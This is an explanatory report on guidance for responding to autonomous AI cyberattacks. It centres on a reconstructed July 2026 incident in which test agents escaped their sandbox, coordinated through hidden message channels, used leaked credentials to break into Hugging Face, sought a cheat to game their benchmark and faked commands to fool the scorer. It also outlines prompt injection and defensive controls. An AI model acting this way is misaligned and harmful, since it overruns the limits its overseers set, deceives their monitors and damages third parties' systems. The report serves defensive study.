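# How AI developers advise responding to autonomous AI attacks

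## What counts as an autonomous AI attack, and who has published guidance

An autonomous AI attack is an intrusion into computer systems in which AI agents choose and carry out most or all of the steps, whether or not a person started it. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to take many steps towards a goal. During 2026, the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, began advising other organisations on how to prepare for and respond to such attacks. Security vendors and government agencies also gave advice. Much of the advice came after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

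Most of it is ordinary computer security done faster, so an ordinary intrusion is the place to begin.

### How an intrusion unfolds, and how defenders respond

An intrusion usually takes five steps. First, the attacker gets in, using either a vulnerability (a software flaw that lets an outsider do what its makers never intended) or a credential (a password, key or token that proves to a system who or what is asking for access). A working method of using a vulnerability is called an exploit. This first foothold rarely gives the attacker much power. It may be a single web server's account, which can read a few files and little else. Second, the attacker gains more privileges, ideally an administrator's. Third, they use those privileges to search the machine for stored credentials. Fourth, they use the credentials for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised system to others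 in the same organisation. Fifth, they do what they broke in to do, which may be copying data out, encrypting it for ransom or breaking something. In real intrusions some of these steps repeat, because a key from the second machine may open a third, where the search starts again.

Agents have not changed this sequence. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), attack tools built around agents use the same techniques against the same flaws as before, but they let attackers go faster, reach more organisations and try more routes into each. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions using ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX is an open-source tool that its developer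 meant for authorised security testing and that attackers adopted.

Two intervals matter to the defender. The patch gap is the time between when a fix for a flaw is released and when it is installed on a given system. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and AI models are good at working backwards from it to an exploit. For this reason, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) puts closing this gap first on its list. Dwell time is how long an intruder is inside a system before being detected. It may reach ten hours if a team reads the night's alerts at nine in the morning, while the fastest attackers in the FBI's account needed no more than three hours.

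Incident response, the organised reaction to an intrusion, usually follows this order: preparation, detection, containment, removal and recovery. Preparation means keeping logs and backups, rehearsing, and deciding in advance who may take a service offline. Detection starts with alerts, many of them false, so analysts first triage them, which means sorting them by urgency and how likely they are to be real. Containment stops the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or cancelling a credential. Removal means closing the way in and deleting anything the intruder left behind, such as hidden accounts. Recovery means restoring systems from clean copies and checking them before reconnecting them.

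Containment comes before removal because responders rarely know at first how far the intruder has got. If they delete one foothold while another survives, they have mainly warned the intruder. But isolating a server to contain the attack also cuts off everyone who relies on it.

The US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA divide the work a little differently in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), their guidance for AI developers. It has a single "respond" stage for collecting evidence and shutting down the activity, and it adds a final "report" stage for telling affected parties, the government and the public.

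### Three situations that need different responses

People speak of "AI attacks" in three quite different situations.

In one kind of attack, people use AI to attack someone else. The FBI describes a campaign in which attackers used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions and took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The user states a goal in plain language, and AI agents turn it into commands. The victim should respond as it would to any other intrusion, but sooner, and should go to the police, because people are responsible for the attack. If the attacker's agents run on a hosted model, the model's developer can also close the attacker's account, but this option is often unavailable. ARTEX works with models from many developers, and Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, were the most common on the attackers' installations that researchers analysed. Anyone can download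 an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so there is no account to close.

Agents can also attack without anyone telling them to. The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-known example. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the code or agent inside it from reaching other systems, and the agents got out. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In a case like this there is no criminal to deter, but a company runs the agents, can switch them off and holds the records of what they did. Once the victim has contained the damage, the most useful thing it can do is find that company. The company has to notice the attack, stop its agents and tell those affected.

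The US agencies call such an event a "control incident". (They write "SI", for super intelligence, where most others write "AI".) They define it as one or more agents taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, and in doing so breaching limits that the operator had set. The definition also covers actions other than hacking, so an agent that makes unauthorised payments would meet it. The agencies also ask developers to watch for near-misses, in which no such breach happened but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

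Attacks aimed at AI systems are a separate category. In *Shields up*, the network-equipment maker Cisco warns its customers that an attacker who compromises a company's own agent gains a new capability. Suppose a company lets an agent read incoming mail and look up customer records. An outsider sends a message containing hidden instructions to pass those records on, and the agent mistakes the instructions for part of its task. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Blocking the outsider's login would not help, because every action came from an account the company had set up. The company has to withdraw the agent's credentials, find the planted text and review everything the agent has done since reading it. NIST, NSA and CISA do not treat a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, reasoning that the agent was following an instruction, even though it came from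 an adversary.

In the first hours, a victim may not know which of these it is facing. A burst of commands at machine speed looks much the same whoever set the goal, and stopping the spread comes first either way. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman treats the Hugging Face intrusion, which nobody intended, as a preview of what a typical attacker will be able to do within months. That seems fair as a claim about capability, but it is less useful to a victim deciding whom to call.

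### From AI-assisted to autonomous

In an AI-assisted attack, people direct it and use AI for some of the steps. Attacks range from AI-assisted to fully autonomous, depending on which decisions people still make.

At the low end of autonomy, people carry out the intrusion themselves and consult a model for help. Cisco describes research from early 2024 in which Microsoft and OpenAI found established hacking groups using language models to read about satellite communications, translate technical documents and get help with code. At a higher level, AI enables someone to carry out an attack they could not otherwise have managed. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a case from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with stolen credentials on devices that had weak passwords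 and no second login check.

Attackers can also delegate a whole stage of their work to agents. In a June 2026 case from the same report, attackers had several agents search security research for new techniques, try them against security products in a test environment and report the results. This was preparation, and there was no victim yet. With ARTEX, the attacker sets the objective and the agents do nearly everything after that. Attacks with at least this much delegation count as autonomous here. In the most autonomous attacks, the agents also choose the target, as they did with Hugging Face.

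Anthropic estimated that agents carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, which it detected in September 2025. The figure indicates that something had changed, but such percentages are a poor measure of autonomy because they depend heavily on what is counted. If a person picks a victim and an agent then tries 10,000 passwords, the agent has performed 99.99% of the actions but made none of the important decisions. An agent that fails often will also score higher than an efficient one, because it takes more actions. Very different attacks can also get similar scores. Both an ARTEX campaign, which has a criminal behind it who can start again, and the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved a company that wants its agents stopped, could score close to 100%.

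The victim would also struggle to work out the percentage, because it sees the commands that reach its systems but not the conversation behind them. It is more useful to ask whether the agents ever wait for a person's approval, and how long they would carry on if that person walked away. If an attack pauses overnight for its operator, defenders can use that time to respond, but otherwise they have only as long as the agents take to finish.

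### Who has published guidance, and for whom

The earliest document, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), was mainly about OpenAI itself. It described the company's safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks that a developer uses to limit harmful use of its models) and announced a plan for trusted access, a scheme that gives vetted defenders models with fewer cyber restrictions. Detailed advice for outsiders came with Anthropic's checklist of 10 April 2026, published the same week the company offered its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive work. Most of the checklist is for organisations with a security team, but a short section at the end is for small organisations, solo developers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) followed on 29 April as a plan for government and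 industry. Cisco's paper is undated, but it discusses Mythos Preview, so it cannot be much older than April.

Documents appeared more frequently after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *Security* page lists Brockman's essay, which gives ten steps for other organisations, under 17 August and a post on the incident under 26 August. On 27 August, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* made separate requests to every organisation, to security companies, to governments and to AI developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies joined OpenAI in the warning. In September, OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* described the "Defense Factory", in which the company's agents continuously find and fix flaws. The "defender's window" is OpenAI's name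 for the period in which defenders can use advanced AI before equally capable attack tools are widespread.

Google and Microsoft have published comparable guidance on a narrower subject, the abuse of ARTEX and similar tools. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers remedies against them. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) covers attacks on financial firms, and its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) is a longer guide from later the same month. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) covers similar material. Meta did not sign the open letter of 27 August, and the reading list attached to CISA's November alert includes items from Google and Microsoft but none from Meta.

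The most recent guidance comes from government. CISA issued its alert on 30 November, and a day later the FBI's director promoted a six-step approach called Countershift (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

| Date | Author | Document | Intended reader | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Dec 2025 | OpenAI | *Strengthening cyber resilience* | Customers, security community | Statement of own safeguards |
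| 10 Apr 2026 | Anthropic | *Preparing your security program* | Security teams; small organisations | Checklist |
| 29 Apr 2026 | OpenAI | *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* | Government and industry | Policy proposal |
| Undated, about Apr 2026 or later | Cisco | *Shields up* | Customers | Recommendations |
| 17 Aug 2026 | Brockman | *The Defender's Window* | Any organisation | Checklist |
| 26 Aug 2026 | OpenAI | *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* | General | Incident report |
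| 27 Aug 2026 | OpenAI and co-signatories | *A call for collective action* | Organisations, vendors, governments, developers | Open letter |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI | *The defender's window is closing* (Defense Factory) | Security and engineering teams | Playbook |
| Oct 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | *Key Practices* | Organisations training or testing agents | Ten practices |
| 21 Oct 2026 | OpenAI | *Democratic governance, part II* | Governments | Policy proposal |
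| 30 Oct 2026 | Google | *ARTEX and Friends* | Security teams | Remediation guide |
| 6 Nov 2026 | Microsoft | *ARTEX abuse expands* | Security teams, especially in finance | Threat report |
| 13 Nov 2026 | FBI | *Threat Overview of ARTEX* | Organisations with internet-facing systems | Alert |
| 13 Nov 2026 | Cisco Talos | *ARTEX and beyond* | Security teams | Threat advisory |
| 25 Nov 2026 | Microsoft | *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* | Security teams | Threat guide |
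| 30 Nov 2026 | CISA | *Defending Against Malicious Use* | Public bodies, critical infrastructure, companies | Alert with actions |
| 1 Dec 2026 | FBI, as reported by Zurier | Countershift | Organisations, critical infrastructure | Six-step approach |

Nearly all the documents from late October onwards deal with people who misuse attack tools. The agencies' *Key Practices* is the only document devoted wholly to how a developer should handle agents that act without instructions, and none of the documents is mainly about attacks on AI systems.

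All the developers' guidance is voluntary, and no regulator checks whether a company has followed Anthropic's list or Brockman's ten steps. The agencies' practices for developers are also voluntary, although Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. However, Anthropic points out that its items map onto SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two standards auditors use to examine companies' security, so auditors already check part of the list at companies that report against those standards. In its October blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

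Several of the companies urging everyone to buy more AI for defence also sell it. Brockman recommends OpenAI's coding agent and its trusted access scheme by name, while granting that competitors exist and that the choice of tool matters less than speed. Cisco sells security products. These commercial interests don't make the recommendations wrong, and Anthropic says it ranked its recommendations by which controls it had seen hold up and which it had seen weaken. But the interests are a reason to look for evidence from outside these companies.

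## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, step by step

There are four main accounts of the intrusion into Hugging Face. Hugging Face published two of them, *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its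 response.

### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software. Each of its 898 tasks identifies a vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to build a working exploit for it. The agent proves the exploit works by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects.

For 198 of the tasks, no model has ever found a solution, however many attempts OpenAI gave it. Some are probably impossible, because a real flaw doesn't always allow a break-in and the test's designers could not always tell whether it did. These 198 tasks caused much of the trouble. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

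Of the two models involved, an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They also lacked the standing instructions that customers' agents receive and the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the intrusion, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its commercial coding product could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 99%. If that holds up, an ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to do this by accident, but these safeguards don't protect against an attacker who removes them on purpose.

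### How isolated agents came to work together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave every sandbox access to an internal package store that fetched it from the internet. The store was built on a commercial product called Artifactory.

Agents had begun leaving notes there during training. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI thinks the models were carrying over a habit from training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps. After agents took control of the store, OpenAI rebuilt it on 5 and 6 July and withdrew the credential that the sandboxes had shared. Two days later, agents found that they could leave messages in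 folder names.

About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted tools, credentials and results, and gave one another assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. That agent appointed "recruiters" to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to run experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, so that the rest could learn from the outcome. An agent working alone could not have run some of these experiments. By 13 July, however, the agents had not found the general-purpose cheat they were looking for, and the investigators could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

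According to OpenAI, the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, having inferred that it might host material from the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers. Within four hours, Greenblatt (2026) notes, they had worked out a universal cheat, a way to produce the flag for any task. They hesitated to use it because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hugging Face seemed to them a good place to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the flags would have passed.

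The transcripts better support the second explanation for the attack itself, although some agents had certainly looked for test material earlier. That explanation also makes the attack harder for defenders to predict. Hugging Face could not have foreseen it by asking what an intruder would gain from its data, because the agents were acting on a mistaken guess about a scorer at another company.

### From the open internet to administrator access

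On 8 July agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package store to reach the public internet. The next day they gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over a computing sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. The customer's application required no login. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and posted them on the message board. Each credential allowed its holder to upload files.

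The agents broke in through workers, the Hugging Face servers that automatically process datasets uploaded by users. One planted dataset made a worker return its own settings, including credentials, and another made a worker run the agents' commands. OpenAI gives times for the main steps that followed.

| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker opens a planted dataset and returns its own settings |
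| 11 July, 05:04 | Live Hugging Face credentials appear on the message board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a worker |
| 11 July, 19:32 | Agents find a private key to the company's code repositories |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Agents extract a key to the company's private network |
| About midnight | Agents gain read-only administrator access to a cluster and list about 54 connected destinations |
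| Early 12 July | Agents start programs of their own with full control of the host machine |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A private 731 MB dataset from CyberGym, a related test, reaches OpenAI's environment |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents join the private network and list the source code they can reach |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code |

The agents went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages as one system) in under 13 hours, and they ran code on 41 workers in all. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the group.

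Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 actions that took place between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 of them on 11 July, or about one every eleven seconds. The total covers the whole campaign, including nearly 5,000 preparatory actions on 9 and 10 July, before any agent had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The attack was already slowing by then, from 3,892 actions on the 12th to 1,130 on the 13th. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs had ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues could identify. The researchers don't know why. Hugging Face's response ended the intrusion, but it is impossible to tell how much further the agents would have gone by 13 July if those runs had continued.

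### Disclosure and attribution

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through AI-assisted alerts and reconstructed it with an open-weight model, after hosted models had refused to analyse the attack data. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried out the attack or who was behind it, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents breaking into its own research systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could cancel the credentials. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its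 own clean-up and had found the name of OpenAI's package store in its evidence.

OpenAI announced this on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under US computer crime law. He compared the case with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and had also begun as an experiment.

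### What the agents took and what they left alone

In its first notice, Hugging Face described unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. In a later reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, it said the customer content accessed was limited to five datasets, whose names and files suggest they were connected to the tests. The agents also read some technical records of customers' searches.

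The figure of five datasets covers only customer content. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also reported access to an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a few code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents opened one secret that contained 136 keys. OpenAI says its agents downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and Hugging Face's internal messaging service.

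The agents could change things as well as read them. On 13 July they altered a private code repository. They also proposed a change to the company's software, which triggered an automatic test run. Nobody merged or released the change.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published packages and the system images it builds from and found them clean. Many other organisations build on what they download from Hugging Face, so a tampered model or package could have spread the attack to them. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

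### Hugging Face's repairs

The disclosure of 16 July lists the repairs in this order:

1. Hugging Face closed the two paths by which a dataset could run code on a worker.
2. It removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines.
3. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution.
4. It added guardrails to its clusters and tightened the rules on what may run there.
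5. It changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

Hugging Face also hired outside forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their access tokens. The agents did most of their work on a Saturday and Sunday, and the fifth repair suggests that this timing hurt the company.

The trade publication Forkast reports that Hugging Face also rebuilt the affected cluster from scratch, stopped ordinary programs in its clusters from querying the service that hands out a machine's cloud credentials, and gave the internal connector that links the clusters separate credentials for each one. The last change addresses the step at midnight on 11 July, when a credential taken from a single worker led the agents to dozens of other destinations.

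Replacing the credentials also protected Hugging Face against a leak that was discovered in September. A group of researchers found that the agents had left pieces of their attack in public view, spread over almost a million shortened web links. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the group decoded more than 80,000 payloads, some of which contained Hugging Face keys. Hugging Face had known that the agents used link shorteners but had not seen this list of links, which had been online for over two months. The keys no longer worked because the company had revoked them in July.

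### Where the accounts differ

The most public disagreement is over how long OpenAI took to notice. Reuters reported in July that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own agent was responsible. Reuters also reported, in a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, that OpenAI and Hugging Face had not discussed the breach until about 20 July.

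OpenAI's chronology contradicts the second claim, because it includes the contact on 17 July. The correction barely helps the company, since its staff still did not know they were asking about their own agents. On the first claim, OpenAI's dates make it look worse than Reuters' dates do. Its agents reached the internet on 8 July, and it did not connect them with the breach until 20 July, twelve days later. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, identifies several missed warning signs from before the breach, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

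In a second Reuters story, carried by CNA as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), researchers who reviewed the activity said that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities in May, nearly two months before the breach. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in August, saying that on 26 May its agents used six exposed user credentials on Hugging Face and set up a relay there to reach other sites. The company treats the episode as separate from the July intrusion because it happened in an unrelated research project and the company found no evidence linking the two. OpenAI may be right that the events were unconnected, but the May episode was still a strong warning, because agents that lacked something they needed had gone to the same company and used the same kind of leaked credential.

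Early reports also overstated the damage at Modal. Fortune (2026) wrote that an OpenAI agent had accessed the company's systems. Modal's technology chief said the agent had hacked one customer's assets, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI likewise wrote in its report that the agents never broke into Modal's underlying platform.

The agents looked for ways to fake the record of their own actions in order to fool the scorer. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or results in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, about 7%. All were small tests, and the preparations for each fake remained visible, but the investigators could not rule out larger fakes that they had missed. Hugging Face's own logs are a valuable check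 because they record what reached its systems, regardless of what the agents' transcripts contain.

### What was new and what was familiar

Most accounts emphasise the intrusion's speed, but 13 hours is not a record, since the fastest ARTEX intrusions in the FBI's account reached privileged access in under three hours. The number of things the agents did at once stands out more. On 11 July, some agents were reading credentials from a worker's settings while others developed a way to read its memory and others a way to run commands on it. A large enough team of skilled people could do the same, but few criminal groups could put hundreds of them on one victim over a weekend.

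Sharing between the agents was newer still. Once one agent had posted a credential or a working method, any of the others could use it, so stopping the agent that had found it would have achieved little. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. The arrangement was vulnerable because it depended on a common channel and a few coordinators. Activity dropped sharply when the coordinators' runs ended.

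The agents used weaknesses that would have been familiar to any security team, though they also found previously unknown flaws in the package store, without which they would have had a harder time leaving OpenAI. At Hugging Face, they began with credentials that users had left in public. The first leak came through an HDF5 feature that lets a data file refer to other files on the same machine. HDF Group, which maintains the file format, says in *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* that this is intended behaviour, documented since version 1.0.0. The feature became dangerous because Hugging Face's workers opened strangers' files while they had access to production secrets. Excessive permissions enabled much of what followed, since a worker whose job was to process datasets could reach a credential for managing clusters.

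OpenAI had made a similar mistake with its package store. Both companies let untrusted users, whether people or agents, send requests to a service with far more access than those users had.

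## Limiting what an attacker can reach

Most of the measures that would have slowed the agents in July don't require AI. An organisation can close known flaws, take machines off the internet, make stolen credentials less useful and stop attackers from using one compromised system to reach the next. Autonomous attacks change which of these measures to prioritise, because some worked only by making an attack too tedious for people to continue.

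### Which flaws to patch first

A large company can have thousands of known flaws waiting for a fix. Anthropic recommends immediately patching everything in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), CISA's list of flaws that attackers are already using, and treating any listed flaw that is reachable over a network as an emergency. For the rest, Anthropic suggests using the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. The organisation picks a threshold and patches everything above it. Anthropic also advises patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, but allows days for other flaws.

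The table applies these rules to six invented flaws, with an EPSS threshold of 10%.

| Flaw | Where it is | On KEV | EPSS | Exploit available | Severity out of 10 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Remote-access gateway, internet-facing | Yes | 62% | Yes | 8.1 | Now |
| B | Payroll server, internal network | Yes | 30% | Yes | 7.5 | Now |
| C | Public website | No | 4% | Since this morning | 7.2 | 24 hours |
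| D | Mail server, internet-facing | No | 45% | No | 6.8 | Days |
| E | PDF reader on staff laptops | No | 12% | No | 7.8 | Days |
| F | Internal reporting tool | No | 0.2% | No | 9.8 | Next routine update |

A team that sorted by severity would start with F, which attackers are least likely to use. Sorting by EPSS alone would put C fifth, even though an exploit for it is already circulating.

Flaws like F still matter when there are many of them. If the company has 900, each with a 0.2% chance of being exploited in the next month, attackers somewhere will probably exploit one or two of them (900 × 0.002 = 1.8). EPSS estimates are also based on past attacks, when writing an exploit usually took a skilled person's time, so they may be too low for flaws that used not to be worth the effort. Anthropic advises automating updates and restarts wherever the organisation can tolerate an occasional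 outage. It also advises teams to plan for ten times as many reported flaws, which is more than they can handle with a weekly meeting and a spreadsheet.

Both KEV and EPSS cover only flaws that have their own public record. Cisco wants to stop publishing a record for every minor flaw and to put the smaller fixes into regular releases, partly to give attackers less guidance. Customers would have fewer records to sort, but a flaw fixed this way would never appear in their queue. An attacker could still find it by comparing the old release with the new one. If other vendors follow Cisco, installing each full release promptly will matter more than ranking individual flaws.

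Organisations also can't patch machines they have forgotten about. Anthropic asks them to keep a current inventory of every internet-facing machine and service, and to shut down any that have no owner or no use. Public search engines index the results of internet-wide scans, so a company can look up its own addresses and see what an attacker would see.

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that securing only some machines achieves little. They built a simulated network of 30 machines, including ten web servers with the same flaw, and put a flag on each machine. With no defence, an attacking agent captured 20 flags. When a defending agent secured one web server, the attacker got in through the other nine and captured 18. When defending agents secured every machine, the attacker captured none, but the defenders had blocked so much incoming traffic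 that nobody could reach the servers. A real company could not do this and keep operating.

### Credentials that lose their value when stolen

Many intrusions need no software flaw. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign by a Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently the one in GAO's February case. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries by using weak passwords on management pages open to the internet. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, an agent took over 11 of the 13 machines it found on a simulated company network in just over four hours. It used default passwords, reused passwords and the company's own administration tools, and exploited no software vulnerability.

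Anthropic advises tying access to hardware. With a passkey or hardware security key, the user's device holds a private key and the website holds a matching public key. When the user logs in, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it and the site checks the signature. An eavesdropper can't reuse anything they intercept, and the device won't sign for a lookalike site at a different address. By contrast, an attacker can intercept a code sent by text message, or trick the user into typing it into a fake page. For production systems and sensitive internal tools, Anthropic also advises verifying the laptop's identity, so that a stolen password is never enough. An attacker who controls the laptop can still act as its user, but only from that machine.

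ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, rates passkeys "very high" for resistance to AI in *Future-Proof Access*, and puts their cost at low to medium. It rates passwords screened against known leaks "moderate" for resistance. These ratings are expert judgement, so their order is more reliable than the exact grades.

Programs have credentials too, and many are permanent keys stored in code or settings. Anthropic recommends replacing them with tokens that expire quickly and permit only a narrow task. In the July intrusion, eleven hours passed between the leak of Hugging Face's credentials and the agents' first command on a worker. A one-hour token would have expired by then, but the agents could have repeated the leak to get a new one, so short lifetimes help most once someone has closed the leak.

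Changing credentials may also fail to keep an attacker out. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added a defending agent to their company network, it replaced every user's password but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there and found a new administrator password in the logs of the defender's commands. The defence tripled the length of the attack, from about four hours to twelve, but did not stop it.

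### Tedious obstacles and hard barriers

Anthropic claims that measures that work by making an attack tedious are much less effective against an attacker that can persist through tedious work. It prefers measures that would still work against an attacker with unlimited patience. The table sorts Anthropic's examples, along with one from AWS, the unalterable backup.

| Measure | Kind | What a patient attacker can do |
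|---|---|---|
| Limits on login attempts | Friction | Wait, or spread the attempts out |
| Services moved to unusual ports | Friction | Try more ports |
| Extra machines to pass through | Friction | Treat each as one more task |
| Codes by text message | Friction | Intercept them or trick the user |
| Hardware-bound credentials | Barrier | Nothing from elsewhere, because the key stays in the device |
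| Expiring tokens | Barrier after expiry | Steal a new one |
| Network paths that don't exist | Barrier | Look for another route |
| Backup copies that even an administrator can't alter | Barrier | Attack the original data only |

The last barrier matters because the attacker in AWS's account went after backup servers, a common step before demanding a ransom.

Anthropic recommends isolating services on a network by identity. Each program has a cryptographic identity, and each service accepts requests only from approved callers. A compromised build server, which assembles new software, then can't query the customer database even if both are on the same network. The older method, segmentation, divides a network into zones separated by firewalls. Anthropic considers it a useful backstop.

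In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) found stronger support for segmentation than that ranking suggests. They ran an attacking agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ten times against each of two simulated networks, always giving a defending agent a 30-minute head start. On the company network, where an intruder could move fairly freely, the attacker won every run and took over between 2 and 12 machines. On the other network, which modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency, firewalls and separate zones stopped it near the edge in nine of the ten runs.

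Persistence did not help the attacking agent on the segmented network. In one run it guessed more than 50,000 passwords and found none that worked. In another it found a valid credential but couldn't use it anywhere because of the firewall. In a third it made over 80,000 guesses without the defending agent noticing, and still took over no machines.

The ten-against-ten comparison can't separate the effect of segmentation from that of better credentials, because the company network also came with factory passwords on its security tools. On each network, the attacker took exactly two machines in one run, but the researchers counted one of these runs as a compromise and the other as a marginal defence. They also argue that runs longer than six hours would have ended the same way. Their group's earlier work gives some reason for doubt, because with no defender present, an agent took over the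 same segmented network after about 48 hours. Segmentation slowed that agent but didn't stop it, because it cracked a shared administrator password that opened six more machines.

The evidence that friction fails is weaker and indirect, since neither experiment tested the effect of adding or removing a tedious obstacle. The attacker in AWS's account had a tool that checked four ports for management pages, so moving a page to one of the usual alternative ports would not have hidden it. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that ordinary language models can solve 80% or more of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared seven models on two simulated attacks. Agents got further when they used more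 computing, and the researchers saw no plateau.

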